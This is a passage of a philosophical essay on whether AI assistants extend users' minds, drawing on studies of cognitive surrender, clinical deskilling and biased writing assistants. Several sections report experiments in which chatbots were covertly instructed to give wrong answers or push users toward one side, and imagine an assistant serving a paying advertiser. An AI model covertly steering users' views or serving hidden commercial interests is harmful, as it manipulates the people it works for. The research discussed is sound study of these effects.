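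A defender of the extended mind can accept part of this. Parts of a mind can be unreliable, and brains also produce false memories that people accept without question. Ruth on a bad day might simply have a larger and less reliable mind. This explains why careless users could qualify as having extended minds, but it doesn't explain why careful users shouldn't.

A better reply is that scrutiny can itself be a habit. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question it when everything seems to be going well. She would presumably stop if it directed her into a river. She trusts the app automatically, but only while nothing looks wrong, and people trust their own memories in much the same way. A man who knows he is bad with names will check that he has remembered one correctly, but he won't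 question his memory of where he lives. Ruth could likewise learn to accept appointments at a glance and slow down for anything medical. Once this became a habit, her checking would be part of how she thinks, and a careful user could meet a sensible version of the condition.

In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) proposes a requirement called maintainability. The user must keep evaluating both the tool and the combined system, because an AI that passes evaluation at first may later fail. Having to examine every output would contradict automatic endorsement, but the two are compatible if Ruth periodically reviews what she relies on the assistant for and accepts routine answers in between.

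However, such habits need feedback, and a poor judgement provides less feedback than a wrong address. Ruth may never find out that a letter described her brother's duties in a way she would not have chosen.

### Extension without automatic trust

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and improves their cognition, such that all or more than all of the benefit is lost when it is removed. The definition does not mention trust. "More than all" covers people who have lost a skill by relying on the extender and are worse off without it than they were before they had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI.

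Their notation distinguishes A[E], a person A extended by E, from A + E, a person and a system working as a pair. A[E] concerns how A performs as an individual. Translation can take either form, or neither. Someone who submits a whole novel to a translation program has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the program's translation and picks up its methods has learned something and no longer needs the program. But a person who knows a little of both languages can work with the program interactively, send it some sentences, keep others, and correct output that makes no sense. This is extension, and that person can produce a better translation than either could alone. The 1998 conditions seemed to exclude this kind of careful user, who is now the best example.

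By this standard, Ruth's letter to her brother was outsourced. She asked the assistant for it, received it whole and sent it. If she had argued with the assistant over each paragraph, the assistant might have been extending her mind, and she would have a better claim to the letter as her own. The standard seems to rank these two cases correctly.

The test of removal is crude, though, because it measures how much a person depends on something, not whether they would stand behind the results. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also say that E's lack of autonomy is crucial, because otherwise the person and E would be collaborating. That condition was easier to meet in 2019 than it is now, when assistants decide when to search and which services to call.

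### Help in forming the intention

Both accounts so far assume that the person already has a purpose and the assistant helps carry it out. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) think that generative AI breaks this assumption. Earlier theorists of extended thinking used the example of a potter whose idea of the pot develops as the clay responds to touch. With generative AI, they write, the clay has begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements.

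They call the result "midtended" cognition, between intended and extended. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. In their opening example, someone at a conference calls the philosopher Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The speaker already held that opinion and lacked only the word. An AI could soon supply missing words while people talk.

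They classify cases by width and depth. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. Depth is how finely its contributions mix with the user's. When a chatbot delivers a finished email or paragraph, the exchange is still a conversation, so Ruth's letter would not count as midtended. It would count if she had typed it herself while the assistant completed her phrases. The deepest contributions would be made at the level of the nerves, which is mostly not yet possible.

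They argue that midtended cognition is not simply extended cognition, because that theory assumed that only the human does the purposeful shaping. It is not quite social cognition either. A writer can ask a colleague why they suggested the word "abstruse", but a language model, in their view, is not an autonomous agent and doesn't understand what it is doing.

People adopt a suggestion for different reasons. It may be what they were about to say, what they could have found with some research, or what they would have thought if they had read another author. These reasons are close to Yudkowsky's idea of what a person would want if they knew more, though Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, who list them, do not make the comparison. They also list trust, laziness and the fear that one's own standards are lower than the machine's. A person's sense of authorship can be the same in every case.

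Their example of a wine order shows how little that sense may prove. A diner hesitates over the list, and a pair of AI glasses whispers "Txakoli Generative", a white wine that suits the fish, the weather and the diner's tastes. The diner might well have picked it if they had noticed it, but they might equally have picked either of two other wines, and the producer of this one paid for the recommendation. Asking whether the diner "really wanted" it may not help, because they may have had no definite wish for the whisper to match. Otto's address, by contrast, was settled before he opened the notebook. If Ruth's view about keeping secrets forms while she accepts one phrase after another, there is no earlier version of it to compare with the letter.

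### Changes made overnight

The neighbour who alters Otto's notebook has to get into his house to do it, but an assistant's provider can alter the assistant for all its users at once, and such changes are often called improvements. A company could also tune an assistant to suit both the user and the company's commercial aims, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo warn that the user would generally have no way to tell.

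In a later work that Clowes and colleagues quote, Vold and Hernández-Orallo argue that if the software is part of the user's mind, the provider may not update it, discontinue it or access its data without informed consent, and that modifying it is comparable to modifying the user's brain. Clowes and colleagues sympathise but show that a general ban on unapproved changes would go too far. They imagine someone whose display supplies facts about women's basketball, some of them wrong because of a bug. Fixing the bug changes what the person believes, but the person wanted accurate facts and would have more reason to complain if the manufacturer didn't fix it. Asking each user for consent would also require the manufacturer to know who they are, which creates a privacy problem.

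The basketball case is easy because the facts decide which version is better. Suppose instead that an update makes Ruth's assistant weigh family more and salary less, so it now recommends the small firm. No fact about the two jobs shows that the old weighting was a bug. Ruth may have come to rely on the assistant's weighting of what matters to her, and someone at the company has changed it, possibly while fixing something else. The case for asking the user's consent is therefore stronger when an update changes how an assistant weighs things than when it corrects facts, although one update may do both.

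Providers can also withdraw a model. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, according to Bye and Kuhlmann, and many protested. Commentators treated the protests largely as evidence of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann object that these commentators treated users' own accounts of what they had lost as symptoms. The objection is fair, but a person can be right that they have lost something and still have been too dependent on it.

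### A part, an adviser or a second agent

Bye and Kuhlmann argue more generally that restricting an assistant can amount to intervening in its user's thinking. Their examples are reminders to take a break, instructions for the assistant to discourage emotional reliance, and the automatic transfer of sensitive messages to a different model. Some people, including some neurodivergent users, report that long conversations with an AI are among the best conditions they have for thinking. An institution that disrupts those conversations owes these users a justification proportionate to what they lose.

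The argument does not depend on the extended mind thesis, as Bye and Kuhlmann themselves say. Even if the assistant is only scaffolding, taking it away interrupts someone's reasoning, just as closing a library would. This makes the argument more secure, but it also means the argument can't show that the assistant is part of anyone's mind. The argument also applies to more than restrictions. If shortening a conversation intervenes in a person's thinking, so does designing the assistant to keep them talking, which Bye and Kuhlmann condemn in commercial companion services. They also hold that users are often uniquely placed to provide the evidence on whether an assistant is extending or harming them. Users do know things that a company doesn't, but someone can feel that their choice of wine is their own even when it came from a paid recommendation.

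Telakivi and colleagues distinguish belonging to a person's cognitive system from belonging to the person as an agent, which is a reason for caution about claiming that an assistant is part of its user's self. Their character Reko installs an assistant to manage a crowded life. It schedules his tasks, drafts his replies and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. After a while he feels that he is no longer in charge, and they conclude that his choices now come from the device and that it has undermined his will. The device may still be as well integrated into his thinking as any notebook. They contrast him with Mari, who has a severe personality disorder and wears a device that helps her control her impulses. It is natural to count her device as part of her as an agent because it helps to make her one, whereas Reko's device is an external hindrance to his agency.

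Oddly, this means the same device could become part of a person or stop being part of them depending on how well things go. That may be acceptable for questions about the will, since people also disown some of what is in their own heads. The greater weakness is that the argument relies on Reko noticing a problem. A man with the same schedule who was delighted with the same assistant would be harder to classify, and such a man is probably more common.

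Oliveira describes the assistant as a second agency that will compete with its user for control of the combined system. Oliveira's examples include music recommendation, where studies suggest that a system built only to match people's tastes can change them. But a system can influence people without being a rival with its own goals, and when the glasses recommend a wine because its producer paid, they serve the producer's goals rather than their own. Still, the trend favours Oliveira's view. Smart and colleagues thought a language model would be a better candidate for an extended system if it ran its own searches, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold thought a tool could extend a person only if it lacked autonomy. Together, these views imply that as assistants do more on their own initiative, they become less like notebooks that extend a person's mind and more like agents that could have notebooks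 of their own. Ruth's three years of notes might then be as much a part of the assistant's memory as of hers.

Treating the assistant as an adviser avoids much of this. People trust good advisers, question them when something seems off, and remain responsible for what they do with the advice. It also keeps attention on the company behind the assistant. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to be biased. If the system is part of her mind, the biased decisions look like hers, whereas if it is a tool, attention turns to the developer. This is a practical reason, and it can't settle where minds end. The word "adviser" also doesn't suit everything the assistant does. Telling a user when their dental appointment is, for example, isn't giving advice.

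It is more plausible that one app does several jobs. When it returns Ruth's own note, it serves the same function as Otto's notebook, and it can be part of her memory if anything outside her head can. When it recommends a job or composes an argument about her father, it is advising her, and the result becomes her own only if she would accept it after thinking it over. Her notes and the app's advice appear in the same window, often in the same sentence. The Digital Andy app can list the passages it retrieved for each answer, and a personal assistant could show Ruth which of her notes it had used, but she still would not know how much of the answer came from them.

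## Reasoning tests in which people adopt a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave measured how closely people examine a chatbot's answers by secretly making about half of the answers wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted 9,593 short reasoning puzzles, most of them with a chatbot they could consult if they wished. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance.

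### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to tell quick intuition from slower reasoning. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, and many don't check that answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

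Shaw and Nave used seven items of this kind from a version of the test reworded to be less familiar. In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, inside the survey. Those with ChatGPT could ask it anything and ignore its answers. For each item, a randomly chosen hidden instruction made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball problem, a participant assigned the wrong answer would have read a confident argument for 10 cents.

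People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the items. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the items right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, including items on which they never opened it. That is a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of just over 14, though Shaw and Nave's summary gives the loss as 15.

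The figure of four in five overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves, so many of those who gave it would have given it anyway. Suppose people consult a wrong chatbot on 100 items. They follow it on about 80 and get at most 20 right. If they are as good at the puzzles as the people who worked alone, they would have got about 46 right without it. By this rough calculation, using the chatbot reduced their right answers by about 26, which is more than half of those they would have given.

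The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who worked alone. Ratings were not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every item, and people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

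### Time limits, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per item. All participants had the chatbot on every item except one, placed at random as a baseline. The time limit cut accuracy on that item from 46.9% to 32.6%, and by a similar amount when the chatbot was available. Correct answers from the chatbot more than offset this loss. Under the limit, people who consulted it at least twice got 71.3% of the items right when it was accurate, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

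In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had got it right. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

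In the second experiment, 170 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy was about the same as on the unaided item. Among those who did consult it, trust in AI was the best predictor of accepting its mistakes. Across all three experiments, each additional standard deviation of trust more than quadrupled the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The same increase in score on a two-minute intelligence test, or on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought, cut those odds by more than half. These two results are less consistent than the one for trust, since neither trait reliably predicted following the chatbot in the second experiment alone.

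### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading from surrender by whether the person keeps reasoning, but their experiments recorded answers, not reasoning. They therefore looked at items where someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted it as surrender if the person gave the same answer, and as offloading if the person rejected that answer and got the item right. Surrender made up 73.2% of these cases and offloading 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the item wrong.

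This scoring misclassifies some people. Someone who worked out 10 cents alone and then asked the chatbot to check, and it agreed, would count as having surrendered, even though careful people ask for second opinions. Someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation wouldn't count. The 73.2% is therefore a good measure of how often people went along with a mistake, but a poorer measure of how often they stopped thinking.

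A more basic objection is that surrender can be rational. Most people take a pharmacist's word on a dose, and they would make more mistakes if they worked it out themselves. If a source is more accurate than you are and you can't tell when it is wrong, you do best to accept everything it tells you. Nave agrees in an interview, the Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), that it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. Shaw and Nave's results support the objection more strongly than their paper makes clear. The table shows the percentage of items people got right, combining those where the chatbot's answer was accurate and those where it was faulty. The 51% for the first experiment is an average of the two figures above.

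| Experiment | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per item | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Most groups did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one. People working alone usually got fewer than half of the items right, so they would have lost nothing by copying all of the chatbot's answers. They also had no reason to expect that anyone had rigged it, and an ordinary chatbot would do much better on puzzles this short. Only the people who received payment and feedback did well enough alone to lose much by copying, and they did about as well with the chatbot as without it.

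Deferring was therefore reasonable for many participants, but it is harder to defend how little they noticed when it was failing. They could easily check an answer, yet they were as sure of the chatbot's mistakes as of its correct answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw as saying that the key issue is calibration, or knowing when the AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you. Shaw tells the Capitol Forum that people may move from one to the other without noticing. Someone who gets good results from an AI on computer code may start asking it about mental health, where its answers could be much worse and the person can't easily find out whether they are.

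This suggests a different line between keeping control and surrendering it, though Shaw and Nave do not draw it. Suppose that Ruth, the bookkeeper, compares her assistant's totals with her own for a month, finds no errors and stops checking. She has still kept control as long as she would start checking again if the accounts stopped balancing. A colleague who never compared any totals has surrendered control, even if every total is right.

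The defence of deferring also assumes that one answer is more accurate than another. Every puzzle in these experiments had a correct answer, so the results concern judgements of fact, not value. Shaw and Nave list moral judgement as a subject for future work. Ruth's assistant may well have better information than she does about rents in the other city, and it would be sensible for her to rely on it. It is much less clear what it would mean for the assistant to be more accurate than Ruth about whether a promotion matters more than evenings with her father. It might correctly predict what she would say after long reflection, but a choice like hers has no obvious equivalent of the feedback that helped people reject the chatbot's mistakes.

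Deferring on questions of fact can even serve a person's volition. Fred will get his diamond more often if he listens to a helper who usually knows which box it is in, and a wrong tip won't change his wish for the diamond.

### Endoscopists working without the AI

Someone who sensibly defers to a chatbot for years may lose the ability to reason without it. Shaw and Nave's experiments were too short to test this. In the second and third experiments, when participants had no time limit or payment, they did about as well on their one unaided item as the people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot, so a few minutes of access evidently did no great harm. Evidence on use over months and years comes from medicine.

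In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021, and afterwards examinations were done with or without it, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

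Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI support.

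The comparison was not randomised, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Part of those falls could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high detection rate over three months will probably have a lower one over the next three, with or without AI.

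With the AI switched on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months before. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have overstated the AI's benefit, because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it. Their data don't show which explanation is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on the question and treats the result as an early signal.

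A larger study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026, found no significant loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Across the three phases, the six experienced doctors did so in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations, and the seven less experienced doctors in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

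This study was not randomised either, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The researchers designed the study to detect a change of about five percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and people may not come to depend on a tool that doesn't help them.

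Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up altogether by the last phase. A decline might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to recognise an adenoma but had got out of the habit of looking hard. The two studies also used different AI systems and counted different things, so this is only a plausible explanation. Even if it is right, students who rely on a chatbot while learning mathematics may never acquire the skill.

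### Losing a skill and keeping a wish

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI still wants to find them, and a driver who can't find the way home without a navigation app still wants to get there. Losing such a skill makes people worse at getting what they want, but it doesn't change what they want, and nothing in these studies suggests that it did.

Losing the skill of working out what one wants would be more serious. To choose between her two job offers, Ruth has to imagine an ordinary evening in the other city, notice that the higher salary excites her less than she expected, and ask herself whether she is staying for her father or because she is afraid to move. If an assistant did this for her for ten years, she might get worse at it. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave compares the capacity for critical thinking to a muscle and hopes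 that people won't lose it. The colonoscopy studies lend this worry limited support, because recognising growths on a screen is a very different skill from understanding oneself, and the studies disagree about whether even that skill declines.

If Ruth did lose this skill, what she said she wanted would be a less reliable guide to her will, and so would her agreement after reflection, because she would be reflecting badly. She could still have a will to consult, because extrapolating her volition would by definition make up for some of the lost skill. But better thinking has to start from things she cares about. If she had stopped caring whether her father knew the truth, adding skill alone would not show what she used to want.

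In conversation, a person who no longer cares can be hard to tell from one who can't explain what she cares about. Without her assistant, Ruth might be unable to tell her brother why it is wrong to keep their father in the dark. But she already thought it was wrong before she asked for the letter, when she couldn't quite say why either. Her actions may be better evidence of whether she still cares than her explanations are. For example, she might change the subject whenever her father asks about his test results because she can't bring herself to lie to him.

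Dolan reports that Shaw advises people who want to protect their own thinking to form an answer first and then use the AI to challenge or expand it. If Ruth wrote her brother two clumsy sentences before opening the assistant, she would also have something of her own to compare with its draft.

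## Writing assistants that shift their users' opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change what people think as well as what they write. The test used the question of whether social media is good for society, which has no answer that people can simply check.

The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, which offered to continue their text when they stopped typing for about a second and a half. They could accept its words one at a time by pressing the tab key. Without their knowledge, an instruction made the model argue to about half of them that social media is good for society and to the others that it is bad. In early trials, the model tended to go along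 with people who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had the opposite effect. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they hadn't simply let it write for them. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Each assistant shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect by the usual conventions.

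Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with its suggestions, and 30% of those who disagreed, said the suggestions were unbalanced. Most didn't think the assistant had influenced their argument.

The experiment's one important weakness was that people reported their earlier opinions only after writing. Jakesch and colleagues chose this order so that people would not commit themselves beforehand. The assistants affected the reports of earlier opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people apparently remembered already holding an opinion they had just acquired.

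### Warnings that did not help

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, March 2026) reports two further experiments, the second of which corrected this weakness. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests, some read a list of the same arguments before writing, and some had neither. Compared with having no help, the assistant shifted people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the list shifted them less. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words.

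In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with an assistant moved towards the position its suggestions supported, and the control group did not move. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view", after which the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

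The researchers told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither group's opinions shifted less. "Nothing helped," says Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, where 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. The biased chatbots generally moved people's opinions in the direction of the bias, and people who noticed it were no less affected.

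A warning did work in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of views on economic policy that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had just read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The warning gave them a reason to resist, and ChatGPT was openly arguing with them. A general warning about bias is harder to use while writing, because it doesn't identify a problem with the sentence on the screen, which may not have one.

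### How long the shift lasts

None of these experiments with writing assistants measured how long the change of opinion lasted. The nearest evidence comes from conversations with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed either to praise it or to give a balanced account. The chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one did, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later.

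Their main experiment is the best evidence so far about everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. It moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert version had few chances to argue. Although the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page, 40% of the people with this version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

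A writing assistant has the same limitation, since it can slant an essay about the death penalty only if somebody is writing one. But this does little to protect Ruth, the bookkeeper, because she raised the subject herself when she asked for a letter about her father's illness.

### Agreeing with a suggestion

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and played each person a recording of their session. The suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. People then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, instead of what they thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A trained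 writer typed as fast as possible to keep the suggestions from appearing.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote more about topics that the assistant had suggested, even in sentences they composed themselves. A writer could therefore judge every suggestion fairly and still produce an essay about addiction and bullying, because the assistant had suggested those topics. People felt in control because they could reject anything they disliked, even though they had no say in which ideas they saw.

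One participant recognised from the recording that they had moved away from a neutral position, and added, "but I was fine with it." Philosophers disagree about whether accepting the change is enough to make the new opinion the participant's own.

### Wanting a desire to move you

Frankfurt gave the best-known argument that a desire is a person's own if the person wants to act on it. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he doesn't want to move him. The other is happy to be an addict and wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to lead to action a second-order volition. In a later essay, he held that it doesn't matter how the person came to identify with the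 desire.

Nora, another invented example, had no firm view of the death penalty until she wrote about it with a biased assistant. She now sincerely thinks it should be illegal, wants her state to abolish it, and wants this desire to decide her vote. Frankfurt's account implies that this desire is hers, though he did not write about writing assistants.

This has the advantage of not requiring Nora to have invented her own values, which nobody does. But the assistant may have produced both her desire for abolition and her approval of that desire. It gave her the Eighth Amendment argument, and she will probably think of that argument if she now asks herself whether she is right to want abolition.

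People also approve of an assistant's words easily. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs giving their political opinions, then showed them versions by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. None of the models had instructions to favour a side. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI's versions made the writers seem more extreme to readers who didn't know which version was which. Most writers had said they wouldn't want this, but when the researchers warned a new group that it tends to happen, people in that group edited and chose the AI's version about as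 often as people who had no warning.

So these writers objected to a kind of change in general but accepted it in the paragraph they were working on. Applying Frankfurt's account requires deciding which of these attitudes represents the writer's own will. The acceptance is the weaker candidate because it was closer to automatic endorsement than to reflective endorsement.

### How the desire came about

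Christman and Mele think that a desire's history matters too. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the way it developed and wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. This holds only if nothing prevented them from reflecting and they were minimally rational and not deceiving themselves.

The recordings in *Reactive Writers* come close to testing this, because people watched their own opinions develop. But the interviewers revealed the assistant's bias only after the interview, so the person who "was fine with it" didn't yet know the most important fact about how their opinion had formed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told participants about the bias afterwards, and their opinions didn't change in response. People can keep an opinion and still object to how they got it, though. A better test would show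 people the recording, tell them about the hidden instruction, and then ask whether they would have objected.

Even then, it would matter whether Nora gave her answer before or after writing. Now that she is convinced the death penalty is cruel, she may forgive the assistant for leading her to what she now sees as the truth. The 2023 experiment also suggests that she can't rely on her memory of what she used to think. Naaman tells Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, and a note like that would at least give Nora something to compare with her current view.

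Mele gives a more extreme example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she came to value her work over many years. Beth is just as talented but less devoted to philosophy, so her dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up entirely happy with her new priorities. Frankfurt's account seems to treat the two women alike, but Mele holds that Beth's new values are not her own in the way Ann's are. The brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her mental life, and in practice she can't get rid of the values they gave her.

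Nora's experience was much milder. She read the suggestions, could have rejected them, and can still change her mind. The assistant's arguments account for only part of its influence, since a list of the same arguments had less effect. Dolan reports several possible explanations: people may infer what they believe from what they have written, adjust their opinion to fit it, or just find the assistant's points easier to recall. In each case, part of the change would have bypassed Nora's judgement, but probably not enough to put her in Beth's position.

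The accounts differ more clearly if we change the story. Suppose Nora still wants abolition but is furious when she learns about the hidden instruction, and says she would have closed the program if she had known. The desire is hers according to Frankfurt and probably Mele, but not Christman. Suppose instead that she has used the assistant for twenty years, has absorbed its view without weighing it, can no longer take the opposite view seriously, and doesn't mind when she finds out. Frankfurt would still call the desire hers, and Christman might, if Nora was able to reflect freely, but Mele would not.

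Christman's test seems too strict in the first of these stories. Suppose a man's sister tricks him into visiting a lung cancer ward. He is furious with her and would never have gone if he had known, but he comes away wanting to give up smoking. The wish still seems to be his, because what he saw was true and he cares about his health. If Nora's case is similar, her anger at the method doesn't settle whether she wants abolition. It would help more to tell her what the assistant left out, such as the best arguments for the death penalty, and see whether she changes her mind. The desire's history would then be a reason to examine it more closely rather than dismiss it.

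### Friends, books and advertising

Her parents, her friends, a few books and a good deal of advertising shaped Nora's opinions on most other subjects, often without her noticing, but nobody concludes that she has no opinions of her own. Anyone who thinks the assistant's influence is different has to explain why.

AI persuasion can be stronger than human persuasion without being different in kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's political opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. But it wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against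 it. Its advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information faster.

Before writing assistants existed, people also often failed to notice what influenced them, such as a friend's enthusiasm or a brand of watch shown in a film. Awareness didn't reduce the shift in the writing experiments, but it still matters because someone who knows an assistant favors one side can decide not to use it. Nora can cancel a newspaper if she dislikes its politics, but she had no reason to turn off an assistant she thought was neutral.

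The chance to reply makes a bigger difference. If Nora gives a friend a good argument for the death penalty, the friend may change their mind, or at least have to answer her. When a participant argued against the assistant in the 2023 experiment, the second hidden instruction steered the assistant back to its side. A book's argument is also fixed, but other people can read it and publish objections, whereas nobody else saw the suggestions on Nora's screen.

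Perhaps the most unusual feature is that the suggestions appear in the writer's own sentence. Advertisements address Nora as "you", but the assistant finished a sentence that she had begun with "In my view". Speechwriters do this for politicians, and some parents do it for children with homework, but it is rare among humans, and people usually know whose words they are using. These features make writing assistants a more worrying influence than most, but each has a human precedent, so the difference looks like one of degree.

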